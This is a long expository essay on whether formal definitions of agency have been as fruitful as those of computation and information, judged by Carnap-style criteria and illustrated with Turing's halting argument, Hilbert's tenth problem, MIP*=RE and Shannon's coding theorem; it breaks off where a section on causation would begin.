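# Have formal definitions of agency been as fruitful as those of computation, information and causation?

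## How to judge whether a formal concept has been fruitful

Agency is the capacity to act, especially in pursuit of goals. People have it, and most would say that cats do too, and perhaps companies. They disagree about bacteria, chess programs and thermostats, partly because nobody has settled what the word requires. Economists, and later artificial intelligence researchers, described agents mathematically, usually as choosers that pick the option with the highest expected payoff. In the past two decades or so, a smaller group of researchers has also tried to define mathematically what makes something an agent at all, how strongly it steers the world, and what must go on inside it.

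Formal definitions of agency are hard to judge by inspection alone, so it is natural to compare them with those of computation, information and causation, three vague notions that twentieth-century researchers made exact. Once Alan Turing and others had defined computation, they could prove that no program can solve certain problems. Claude Shannon's definition of information led to a formula for the fastest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably. Judea Pearl and others developed a formal theory of causation that gives exact conditions for identifiability, meaning that the available data and stated assumptions suffice to compute a quantity such as the effect of a drug. Judging whether definitions of agency have been as fruitful requires a standard of fruitfulness, and the usual starting point is the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

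### Carnap's method

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a procedure he called explication, which replaces a vague concept (the explicandum) with a precise one (the explicatum) that can serve the same purpose in a theory.

Georg Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides explication into two phases. First, the theorist clarifies the vague concept informally by giving clear cases and non-cases and separating its different senses. Someone explicating "true" would set aside the carpenter's sense and the one in "a true democracy". The theorist then writes explicit rules for the new concept in the vocabulary of the theory that will use it. Because the old concept is inexact, no single replacement is the correct one, and several may be adequate. So the existence of many conflicting definitions of agency does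 not by itself count against any of them.

Carnap judged replacements for existing concepts by four criteria, all matters of degree. Similarity means that the new concept can stand in for the old one in most of the cases that matter. The match need not be close. When zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish with one he labelled *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", the new concept excluded whales, and he thought this improved zoology. Exactness means explicit rules of use. Simplicity matters mostly for choosing between concepts that otherwise do equally well. Later writers have come to regard fruitfulness as the most important criterion. Carnap considered a concept fruitful if it was "useful for the formulation of many universal statements", which are empirical laws for a nonlogical concept and theorems for a logical one.

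Carnap's example for laws was temperature. "Warm" and "hot" are good enough for everyday use, but the ideal gas law (PV = nRT), which relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature, needs a number on a scale. Temperature also appears in many other laws and distinguishes cases that feel the same to the touch. For theorems, Carnap's example was arithmetic. Mathematicians can simply assume Giuseppe Peano's axioms for the natural numbers, but Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell defined zero, one and addition in terms of sets, and one can prove the axioms from those definitions.

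A formal concept should be similar to the ordinary concept it replaces. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, W. V. Quine recast this requirement in terms of the jobs the old concept does. The one job of an ordered pair is to ensure that (x, y) equals (z, w) only when x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition of the pair as the set {{x}, {x, y}} does that job, although nobody meant such a set when talking about a pair. P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary concept with a scientific one changes the subject and leaves the philosopher's original problem where it was. This worry applies to agency, since a definition could support a rich body of mathematics and still have little to do with anything that acts. A formal concept of agency must at least do some of the old concept's jobs, such as helping us decide when to predict a thing's behaviour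 from its goals.

Carnap's division between laws and theorems does not fit agency neatly. An agent defined as a mathematical object is a logical concept, so no observation could refute a theorem about it, but whether a particular bacterium or language model fits the definition is an empirical question. Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025) describes the field of that name, which seeks a general theory of agents, as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon by almost exclusively mathematical means. An anonymous commenter replied that without experiments one cannot know whether the mathematics corresponds to anything. Altair answered that tests would come once there was a theory that made strong claims, and that after more than three years of work there was not yet one.

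Both have a point, but agency's mixed status doesn't set it apart from computation, information and causation. Their theorems hold for models, and an engineer or epidemiologist still has to check that the model fits the case at hand. So it seems fair to judge agency on both halves of Carnap's criterion.

### Later accounts of fruitfulness

Carnap's standard suits physics and mathematics, but Philip Kitcher objected that it suits biology, the earth sciences and the human sciences badly because they produce few universal laws. He proposed that a concept is fruitful when it helps to answer significant questions, whether they matter for practical reasons or out of curiosity. His examples of such questions for the concept of a gene were whether genetics reduces to physics and chemistry, whether one can speak of a "gene for" some trait without falling into genetic determinism, how to find the genes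 in a fully sequenced genome, and how to rank genomes by complexity. A definition of the gene could help answer all of these without appearing in any universal law.

In judging fruitfulness, Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck emphasize new knowledge about the phenomena that the old concept covered. We would learn nothing from a new concept that matched the old one perfectly, so fruitfulness depends on some mismatch and is in tension with similarity. Dutilh Novaes and Reck compare explication with simple statistical formulas that outperform experts. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicted the future prices of Bordeaux vintages from three weather figures with over 90 percent accuracy, and did much better than predictions based on the prices of the young wines, which largely reflect the opinions of professional tasters. A formula for telling neurotic from psychotic patients by their scores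 on a personality test is right in 70 percent of cases, against 55 to 67 percent for clinicians. These formulas are not quite explications, since their purpose is not to form concepts, but they illustrate the advantages of exactness. They ignore most of what an expert would consider relevant, always give the same output for the same input, and take no insight to use. A definition of agency that only a good judge of agents could apply would lack that last advantage.

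Mark Pinder holds that a replacement concept is fruitful insofar as adopting it brings progress on the theoretical goals of whoever is replacing the old one. His main example is the word "planet". Astronomers had found bodies such as Eris that resembled Pluto, and the old concept, which amounted to a list of nine examples, gave no principled way to classify them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union considered a draft definition under which, in simplified form, a planet orbits the Sun and is massive enough for its own gravity to make it round. Pluto and Eris both meet it. The definition that the union adopted also requires the body to have cleared its neighbourhood of debris, which excludes both.

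Pinder finds two goals behind the union's decision: clear names, and a classification that reflects current understanding of the solar system. Either definition would have made names about equally clear, but the added condition reflects how the solar system formed. The ratio of a body's mass to the combined mass of everything else in its neighbourhood is above 5,000 for each of the eight bodies from Mercury to Neptune, but only 0.07 for Pluto, 0.1 for Eris and 0.33 for the largest asteroid. The eight came to dominate their regions, while the others stalled before they could. Pinder concludes that the adopted definition was the more fruitful of the two.

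The other accounts need not agree. By Carnap's standard the two definitions are roughly equally fruitful, because the vote gave astronomers no new law and at best brought the search for laws a step closer. If fruitfulness means new knowledge about the phenomena, the vote itself taught nobody anything about Pluto. A defender could reply that the definition and the theory of planet formation developed together, and Pinder does think they are hard to separate. On Kitcher's account, the verdict depends largely on whether "Is Pluto a planet?" is a significant question, and the two definitions give opposite answers to it. Pinder's own verdict would change with the goals, so someone studying why large bodies become round would have reason to prefer the draft.

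If the people who construct a concept also set the goals, each definition of agency may count as fruitful by its makers' own standards, which makes it hard to compare fields. Pinder's account limits this problem, because the goals must aim at better theories and outsiders may judge a goal to be a dead end, as most philosophers now judge the project of reducing all science to statements about sense-data. Even so, comparing definitions of agency with Turing's and Shannon's requires a standard that does not depend on what the definers hoped to achieve.

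### Why the number of theorems is a poor measure

Counting the universal statements a concept yields is not a good way to judge its fruitfulness, though Carnap's phrase "many universal statements" suggests it. Any exact definition yields theorems, including useless ones. Call a system "primal" if its number of possible states is a prime number. Two independent primal systems never combine into a primal system, because the number of states of the combined system is the product of two primes, which is never prime. This theorem is exact, universal and true, but useless. Counting also fails because universal statements have trivial variants, a problem that, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Carnap did not address. Whatever holds of all agents also holds of all agents with at least two states, of all agents with at least three, and so on.

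Theorems have also become easy to produce. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. When a single release can be that large, the number of theorems about a concept mostly reflects how much effort and computing power went into proving them. Such manuscripts are interesting because they bear on problems mathematicians already wanted to solve.

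### Four questions

Taken together, the accounts suggest four things to ask of any formal concept:

1. Did it settle a question that people were asking before the concept existed?
2. Did it allow someone to prove a limit, or an exact condition, that covers a whole class of systems?
3. Does it give a procedure that someone can run on a particular case?
4. Has it found use outside its own field?

The requirement that a fruitful concept must have settled a question comes from Kitcher, but here the question must also be older than the concept. Otherwise, definers could always pose a question in their new vocabulary and then answer it. This restriction deals with much of the difficulty about goals, since nobody can tailor an old question to a new definition.

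Limits and exact conditions preserve what was right in Carnap's interest in universal statements. A limit is something no member of a class can do, however well it is designed. An exact condition separates the cases where something is possible from those where it is not, which is more informative than a list of examples or an assumption strong enough to guarantee the conclusion. But a result can have this form without being fruitful, as the theorem about primal systems shows. The class must also be one that people already had reason to care about, such as all computer programs or all noisy channels.

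The requirement of a procedure comes from the comparison with statistical formulas. A quantity that no computer could calculate may still appear in excellent theorems, but nobody can use it to tell whether a particular system is an agent. Use in other fields is a check on the definers' enthusiasm, because outsiders will adopt a concept only if it serves their own goals. A passing citation does not count as use, for example when an economist mentions a definition of agency in an introduction and then proceeds without it. Carnap thought a scientific concept more fruitful the more it connects with other concepts on the basis of observed facts.

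The answers are matters of degree, and no formula combines them. A concept that does very well on one question could count as fruitful even if it fails the other three. The following sections apply the same four questions to computation, information and causation, and then to each formal concept of agency.

The comparison is a harsh one, for two reasons. Most formal concepts of agency are decades younger than Turing's or Shannon's work, and uptake in other fields takes time. The three comparison cases are also famous because they succeeded. The anonymous commenter on Altair's essay suggested that computation may be close to a one-off in how well it lends itself to formal treatment, and that people forget the elegant mathematics that never found an application. Another commenter, with the username aysja, answered that most experiments end up forgotten too, and that the value of the few conceptual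 successes has been enormous. Both observations seem right to me in substance, and neither

 makes the comparison idle. Falling short of Turing and Shannon is the normal fate of a formal concept, so what deserves attention is where a given concept of agency falls short, and by how much.

### Whether agency has a formal definition at all

Some researchers doubt that it makes sense to look for a formal definition of agency. In "Realism about rationality" (2018), the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can write an exact equation for momentum and prove things about it, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence and rationality resemble fitness, and criticised a widespread habit of treating them like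 momentum. Ngo also compared agency with tables and democracy. Philosophers do not expect a formal definition of a table, and on this view it is sensible to treat agency as a loose cluster of traits and study which of them matter and how they interact.

One reply was that fitness is a poor example for this purpose, because biologists can define it as an expected number of descendants, and population genetics is thoroughly mathematical. But they have no formula for calculating an organism's fitness from its traits. If agency were like fitness, formalizing it could produce good general theorems but poor procedures for particular cases, and agency would still be very different from a concept like "table". Another commenter argued that better minds need not be simpler to describe, since the faster methods of multiplying matrices are far more complicated than the schoolbook one. The reply was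 that a theory can be simple even when the best algorithms are not.

Abram Demski, who works on theories of agency, replied that giving up realism about rationality would change little in how important such research seemed. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* helps separate two doubts that the debate had mixed together. Ngo doubted that a precise theory exists, while Rohin Shah doubted that having one would help anybody make AI systems safe, since real systems are several levels of abstraction above any such theory and imprecise theories do not carry over that far. Demski answered that knowing how to build an agent from the ground up would help predict, at least roughly, what an agent built some other way will do. In a later comment on Altair's essay, Ngo reported having moved dramatically over the previous few years, to a position very close to the realism that the 2018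 essay had criticised.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more recent version of this doubt in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score for it indicates only how well some formal model fits the system. Part of their case is that the same behavior can fit goals described more or less finely. A tennis player may aim to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell from the outside which of these goals the player has. The problem is real, but a concept that depends on a model can still be fruitful. Causal effects also depend on an assumed causal model, and researchers have used them widely.

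We can examine the record without settling whether agency is more like momentum or more like a table. We can check whether a given definition helped to answer an old question and whether somebody can run the proposed test on a case. The record is also some evidence on that dispute. Repeated failure on all four questions would favour Ngo's earlier view, although it could not rule out a better definition later.

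### The basic model

Much of the mathematics of agency uses one model, the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is for the agent. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy's regret is the value of the best possible policy minus its own value.

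Suppose a mouse stands at one end of a three-cell corridor, with cheese in the far cell. The mouse makes two moves, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it was. The cheese cell has reward 1 and the others 0, with no discounting. A mouse that always heads for the cheese reaches it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and no policy does better. A mouse that chooses its direction by a fair coin flip for each move reaches it with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, so its regret is about 0.61.

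Without the cheese, every cell has reward 0, so every policy is optimal and the coin-flipping mouse has no regret. Rajcic and Søgaard make the same point with a mouse in a grid without cheese, where random wandering is indistinguishable from the pursuit of absent cheese. Anything has zero regret under a constant reward function, so zero regret for some reward function is no evidence of agency. An MDP includes something that chooses the actions but doesn't specify what kind of thing it could be.

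## What the definitions of computation and information proved

### A question older than the definition

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann published a logic textbook that posed what they called the main problem of mathematical logic. The problem was to find a procedure that determines, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". A formula is valid if it is true whatever its predicates mean and whatever objects it is about. For example, "everything either has property F or lacks it" is valid, but "something has property F" is not.

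*The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why so many logicians cared about the decision problem (*Entscheidungsproblem* in German). They hoped to write mathematics as consequences of axioms, and a decision procedure would then let them determine, without any insight, whether a statement followed. Heinrich Behmann, one of Hilbert's assistants, called such a procedure a philosophers' stone and imagined delegating proofs to "mathematical laborers". Logicians could also have used it to check whether a set of axioms was consistent, by testing whether some statement and its negation both followed.

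By the early 1930s logicians had procedures for parts of the problem. One covered formulas whose predicates each describe a single thing ("x is red", but not "x is taller than y"), and others covered formulas in which "for every" and "there is" occur only in certain patterns. Hilbert expected a procedure for the whole problem. G. H. Hardy hoped there was none, because one would leave mathematicians with nothing to do. In 1927 John von Neumann suspected that there was none, but admitted that "no clue whatsoever exists" about how to prove it.

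Proving a positive answer would not have required a general definition of a procedure. Someone could have presented a particular procedure, and other logicians could have checked that it worked and that a person could follow it by rote, as with truth tables. A negative answer is a claim about every procedure, including those nobody has thought of, so it cannot be proved by showing that particular candidates fail, however many are tried. To prove it, logicians first had to define the whole class of procedures exactly enough to reason about it.

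### Turing's machine

Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) defined computation by analysing how a person calculates on squared paper. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. A reader can recognise Theorem 12 at a glance, for example, but to check a reference to Theorem 157767733443477 they have to compare the digits one by one, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. The person can be in only finitely many states of mind that matter to the calculation, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. At each step they change at most one symbol or shift their attention a limited distance, and anything more complicated breaks down into such steps.

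A Turing machine is this person with everything else removed. It has a tape divided into squares, and at any moment it scans one of them. It is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions. A table fixes what it does for each combination of condition and scanned symbol: what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which condition to go into next. One of Turing's first examples prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, using four conditions. In the first it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it just moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first. (The blank squares in between leave room for rough work.)

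Since the table is finite, one can write it as a string of symbols, or even as a single whole number, and put that on the tape of another machine. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine and carries out the same computation. Nearly every modern computer follows this basic logical model and keeps its programs in memory along with its data.

No one can prove that Turing's machines capture everything people meant by a mechanical procedure, because the old notion was informal. Turing conceded that all arguments for this "are bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition". But there was other evidence. The American logician Alonzo Church had proposed a very different definition a few months earlier, based on repeated substitution in formulas, and Turing showed that the two definitions pick out the same functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia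 of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory. He accepted that the formal definitions matched the informal notion only after seeing Turing's analysis, which he later called correct beyond any doubt. Emil Post, who was more cautious, considered the match a working hypothesis and objected that presenting it as a definition made people forget to keep checking it.

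In nearly ninety years, no one has found an agreed counterexample to Turing's definition, so it matches the informal notion of a procedure much more closely than Carnap's *piscis* matched the everyday notion of a fish. This fits badly with Dutilh Novaes and Reck's idea that a new concept teaches us something only where it departs from the old one. Turing's concept apparently departs from the old one nowhere, yet it made it possible to make exact statements about all procedures at once.

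### The halting argument

The best-known limit on computation concerns the halting problem: given a program and an input, determine whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. The usual proof, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024) present it in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, goes like this:

1. Suppose that there is a program H that gives the right answer for every program and every input.
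2. Write a new program Q, which takes the text of a program p as its input. Q first uses H to find out whether p would stop if it were run on its own text.
3. If H's answer is yes, Q goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is no, Q stops immediately.
4. Now run Q on its own text. If Q stops, that is because H's answer was no, meaning that Q does not stop. If Q runs forever, that is because H's answer was yes, meaning that Q does stop.
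5. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

The argument applies to any H, however large it is and whatever ideas it uses. It needs only that H is a program, so that Q can contain it, and that programs can take programs as input. Both facts follow from Turing's definition, which is why the argument can prove that no method exists, not just that nobody has found one.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither this argument nor the word "halt" appears in Turing's paper. Turing's machines were supposed to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and defective ones printed only finitely many. Turing first proved that no machine can distinguish the good ones from the defective ones. If one could, we could build a machine that goes through the whole numbers in order, tests whether each one encodes a good machine, and prints the first digit of the first good machine's output, the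 second digit of the second's, and so on. Every stage would finish, so the new machine would itself be good. But when it reached its own number, it would have to find a digit of its own output by carrying out the instruction to find that same digit, and it would never get any further.

From this Turing derived that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. This is essentially the halting problem, since any machine can be rewritten to halt exactly when it would have printed a 0. Stephen Kleene gave the modern argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the term "halting problem" in 1958.

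To get from machines to logic, Turing wrote down a formula for each machine that describes its table and blank starting tape and asserts that a 0 eventually appears. He showed that the formula is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. So a procedure for recognising provable formulas would also determine which machines print a 0, and no procedure can do that. Gödel had already shown that the provable formulas of first-order logic are the valid ones, so Hilbert and Ackermann's problem has no solution. Church had published the same conclusion a few months earlier.

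Davis noticed in the 1960s that Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 was already enough to establish this. But nobody saw the consequence in 1931, and a definition like Turing's or Church's was still needed to state it precisely, because it is a claim about all mechanical procedures.

The result rules out a single program that handles every case, but leaves open how many cases some program can handle. We can find out that a program stops by running it, and we can detect that it is stuck in a loop if it returns to exactly the same state as before. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating a state. Turing concluded that different areas of mathematics would have different procedures, and computer scientists now have a large collection of them.

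This affects how well computation does on the third of the four questions, whether the concept gives a procedure that someone can run on a particular case. One can show that a problem is solvable by writing a program, and that it is unsolvable by reduction, encoding machines in the problem so that a solution to it would also solve the halting problem. Turing's step from machines to formulas was a reduction. Both methods have worked on a huge range of cases, but they take ingenuity, and it follows from the theory itself that no mechanical test can sort all problems into solvable and unsolvable.

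### Equations that imitate programs

The other early success was on the tenth of the twenty-three problems that Hilbert posed in 1900. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients for which we want whole-number solutions. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, but x² − 4y² = 2 has none, because x² would have to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and no square does. Hilbert asked for a process to determine, for any such equation, whether it has a solution. Koymans and Pagano (2026) recount how the problem was resolved in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*.

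If a Diophantine equation has a solution, we will eventually find it by trying all combinations of whole numbers one after another. But if we haven't found one yet, we don't know whether to keep looking, just as we don't know whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson set out to show that the resemblance is exact, and that Diophantine equations can imitate any computation.

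Their main tool was an equation with one number, a, left open. Such an equation picks out the values of a for which it has a solution. For example, a = b² + c² + d² + e² picks out the whole numbers from zero upwards, because each of these is a sum of four squares and no negative number is. They wanted to show that every set whose members a program can list is picked out by some equation. By 1960 they had shown this for equations that may have unknowns in the exponents. To remove the unknown exponents, they needed a polynomial equation that captures the relation between n and 2ⁿ, or between n and something else that grows as fast. The problem stayed open for about twenty years after Robinson identified it, and many mathematicians doubted that such an equation existed.

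In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich found a polynomial equation linking the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), which grow exponentially, to their positions in the sequence. Together with earlier results, this showed that any set whose members a program can list can be defined by a polynomial equation. The programs that stop form such a set, since a program can run all programs side by side and note each one that finishes. So there is a single polynomial equation, with a left open, that has a whole-number solution exactly when program number a stops. Hilbert wanted a method for deciding whether any such equation has a solution, but that method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

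Mathematicians have since learned a lot about which kinds of equations an algorithm can test for solutions. By a theorem cited in *On Diophantine equations over the integer rings of quadratic fields* (2026), no algorithm can do this even for equations with 11 whole-number unknowns, and the paper itself proves a similar result with 16 unknowns for number systems that contain the square root of some whole number. Koymans and Pagano report that most experts believe there is an algorithm for equations with only two unknowns. Their earlier paper, *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* (2024), proved that there is no general algorithm for any infinite number system built from finitely many elements by adding, subtracting and multiplying. The fractions are not such a system, and in February 2026 the problem was still open for them. Later that year, *The first-order theory of the ring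 of integers of any abelian extension* (2026) proved undecidability for all first-order statements, not only equations, in another large family of number systems. So mathematicians are still using the concept from 1936 to prove new theorems in number theory.

### From halting to quantum physics and operator algebras

The second example is more surprising because the question involved seems to have nothing to do with procedures. In 1976 Alain Connes, working on the infinite-dimensional algebras that von Neumann had introduced, raised what became known as the embedding problem, which is roughly whether finite matrices can approximate every algebra of a certain type. Five computer scientists and mathematicians answered it in 2020 by studying games.

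In these games a referee sends a question to each of two players, who cannot communicate, and decides from their answers whether they win. In the simplest interesting game, each player receives a random bit and replies with a bit. They win if their replies match, except when both received a 1, in which case their replies have to differ. Players can win at most 75% of the time without entanglement, and about 85% of the time if they share entangled quantum particles. The best winning chance for entangled players is called the game's entangled value.

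*MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn any Turing machine into a game of this kind. Entangled players can win with certainty if the machine stops, but at most half the time if it never does. The construction starts from games that check whether the machine stops within n steps, which are easy to design. The hard part is compressing a game, so that a referee with the resources for n steps can check 2ⁿ steps by making the players do the work and testing them for honesty. A game built to be its own compressed version then covers any number of steps. So no program can tell games with entangled value 1 from games with entangled value at most one half.

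This bears on an old question of Boris Tsirelson's about quantum mechanics. Physicists have two ways to describe separated players. The first gives each player their own system, with a joint state across the two. The second uses a single system and requires only that the players' measurements don't interfere with each other. Tsirelson originally thought that both descriptions allow the same behaviour, but it turned out that nobody had a proof.

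Suppose the two descriptions allow the same behaviour. Then there is a program that estimates the value of any game. To get lower bounds, the program tries strategies that use larger and larger finite systems. This works because, as *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) explains, one can list enough of these strategies to come as close as one likes to all the others. To get upper bounds, the program runs a known sequence of calculations that approaches the best winning chance under the second description. The bounds close in on the same number, so the program can eventually tell 1 from one half. But no program can do that, so the descriptions differ. Earlier work by other mathematicians had shown that this would also give a negative answer to Connes's question. More recently, *MIPco=coRE* (2025) showed that under the second description the games can express exactly the problems whose "no"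 answers a Turing machine can confirm in finite time. Under the first, they can express exactly those whose "yes" answers it can confirm.

The proof, which came 84 years after Turing's paper, is one of the best answers to the fourth question, about use outside the concept's own field. It uses the fact that no program can do a certain task to show that certain algebras exist, though Connes had not asked about programs.

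### Entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Laboratories, did for information much of what Turing had done for computation. Communication engineers already wanted to know, for practical reasons, how quickly they could send messages over a line of a given quality. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had begun to work on this question in the 1920s. By the 1940s, new transmission methods used more bandwidth to resist noise better, and Shannon (1948) noted in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that these methods had increased interest in a general theory.

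Shannon ignored what messages mean and considered only which message was sent out of those that might have been. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

bits per symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Now take a source that produces A half of the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Its entropy is 1.75 bits. If we write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, we use 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, compared with 2 for a code that gives every letter the same length. Shannon proved that no code from which one can recover the letters does better on average than the entropy, and that by encoding long blocks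 of letters together one can always get as close to it as one likes.

Shannon also showed that this formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets a few reasonable conditions on a measure of uncertainty. But he remarked that the theory did not need this result, and that the real justification of the definitions would lie in their implications. Carnap set much the same standard in his book two years later.

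For noisy lines we need a second quantity. Let X be the symbol sent and Y the symbol received. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. The mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The mutual information between X and Y is zero if knowing Y doesn't change the probabilities for X, and equals the entropy of X if Y always determines X. A noisy channel is treated here as a table of probabilities that gives, for each symbol sent, how likely each symbol is to be received. Its capacity C is the largest mutual information between the symbol sent and the symbol received, over all choices of how often to send each symbol.

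### The noisy-channel theorem

Suppose a line flips each bit with probability 0.11, independently of the others. This is a binary symmetric channel. The line carries the most information when we send 0 and 1 equally often, so that H(X) = 1. When we receive a bit, we still don't know whether it was flipped. That uncertainty is H(0.11), the entropy of an event with probability 0.11, which is about 0.5 bit. So the capacity is 1 − H(0.11), or about 0.5 bit for each bit sent.

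It is not obvious that this number means anything in practice. The natural way to fight noise is repetition. If we send every bit three times and take the majority, the rate falls to a third and 3.4% of the bits still come out wrong. Sending each bit five times reduces the errors to 1.1%, but the rate falls to a fifth. It looks as if we could eliminate errors only by letting the rate fall to zero, and according to the usual account that is what engineers expected.

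Shannon proved that for any rate below a channel's capacity, C, there are codes that make the probability of error as small as desired. For any rate above C, there is a positive error probability that no code can go below.

The binary symmetric channel shows why both halves are true. When 1,000 bits are sent, about 110 of them will flip. This can happen in roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ ways, so for each string sent, there are about 2⁵⁰⁰ strings that might plausibly arrive. The receiver can tell messages apart only if these sets of strings hardly overlap. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of this length, there is room for about 2⁵⁰⁰ messages, or 500 bits of message in 1,000 uses of the line. If the sender tries to send much more than this, the sets will overlap and the receiver will have to guess.

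To show that we can get close to this limit, suppose we want to send 400 bits in 1,000 uses. We assign a random string of 1,000 bits to each of the 2⁴⁰⁰ possible messages and give the receiver the full list. The receiver looks for a string on the list that differs from what arrived in at most 140 places. This fails if the line flips more than 140 bits, which happens a little over 0.1% of the time. It can also fail if another string on the list is that close, but this is so unlikely for any one random string that the probability is less than 1 in 50,000 even with 2⁴⁰⁰ strings. So all 400 bits get through correctly well over 99% of the time. Repeating each bit three times would take 1,200 uses and get about 13 bits wrong. With longer blocks the failure probability shrinks towards zero, and the same argument works for any rate below the capacity.

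### Codes that approached the limit

But the receiver has to compare what arrived with 2⁴⁰⁰ strings, which no computer will ever do. Shannon's proof showed that good codes exist but didn't provide a usable one. For decades, practical codes needed noticeably more power than the theorem requires, and engineers could use the theorem to calculate how much more. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes, in which two simple decoders pass their estimates back and forth until they agree. These codes needed about 0.7 decibels, or roughly 17%, more signal power than the minimum.

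Arıkan (2008), in *Channel polarization*, found codes that provably reach the limit and are practical to run. An example with two uses of the line that flips 11% of bits shows the basic step. The sender sends the sum of two message bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they match) on the first use, and the second message bit on the second use. The receiver estimates the first message bit by adding the two received bits. The estimate is wrong if exactly one of them was flipped, so this is like using a worse line, with a capacity of about 0.29. Once the first message bit is known, the receiver has two separate readings of the second message bit, which is like using a better line, with a capacity of about 0.71. The two capacities still add up to 1.00, twice the original 0.50.

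If we keep repeating this on the resulting lines, almost all of them end up either nearly perfect or nearly useless. Since the total mutual information never changes, the fraction of nearly perfect lines must approach the original capacity. We send message bits over those and fixed bits over the rest. The work of encoding and decoding a block of N bits grows only in proportion to N log N. Arıkan proved this for lines with two input symbols used equally often, and *Polarization for arbitrary discrete memoryless channels* (2009) extended the method to larger alphabets. 5G mobile networks now use these codes, called polar codes. Arıkan's proof depends on mutual information being conserved at each step, so Shannon's concept helped to design the code as well as to set the target.

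### How information does on the four questions

The question Shannon answered was older than his definition of information, but much less precise than Hilbert's. Hilbert and Ackermann could have recognised a solution to their problem in 1928, whereas Nyquist and Hartley had no agreed way to say what the best possible rate over a noisy line would be. Shannon's definitions were useful partly because they turned this practical concern into a question with an answer. His theorem is about as strong as a result on limits and exact conditions can be, because it covers every possible code and the same number separates the possible rates from the impossible ones.

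The definition of information also does better than that of computation at giving a procedure. Anyone who knows a channel's probabilities can calculate its capacity, by hand in the case above and numerically for other channels where the noise on one symbol does not depend on earlier ones. This doesn't help much if the probabilities are unknown, since estimating mutual information from data can take very many observations.

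The definition of information has also been useful in other fields, such as gambling. In 1956 John Kelly, also at Bell Laboratories, considered a gambler who receives tips over a noisy line. Suppose the bets are on a fair coin at even odds, and 11% of the tips are wrong. The gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if he stakes 78% of it on each bet. It then grows by an average factor of 2 to the power 0.5 per bet, so it doubles about every two bets. The exponent is the capacity of the line, even though nobody is using a code or trying to reconstruct a message. Control theorists have similarly used mutual information to bound how far a controller can reduce a system's entropy. Many other applications were looser, and in 1956 Shannon complained that information theory had become a bandwagon, and that borrowing its vocabulary was no substitute for doing the work in one's own field.

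In 1952 Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed a rival to Shannon's definition that measures the information in a sentence by its meaning. The more possibilities a sentence rules out, the more information it has. This is closer to the ordinary notion of information than Shannon's definition, on which a page of random letters contains more information than a page of a novel. But it also implies that a contradiction has the most information of all, since it rules out everything. Philosophers still discuss the proposal, but it has led to nothing like the coding theorem, which Shannon proved using a definition further from the ordinary notion.

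Shannon published his coding theorem in the same paper as his definition of information, and Turing published his solution of the decision problem in the same paper as his definition of computation. Each already had a problem and chose a definition that would let him solve it.

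## What the formal theory of causes proved

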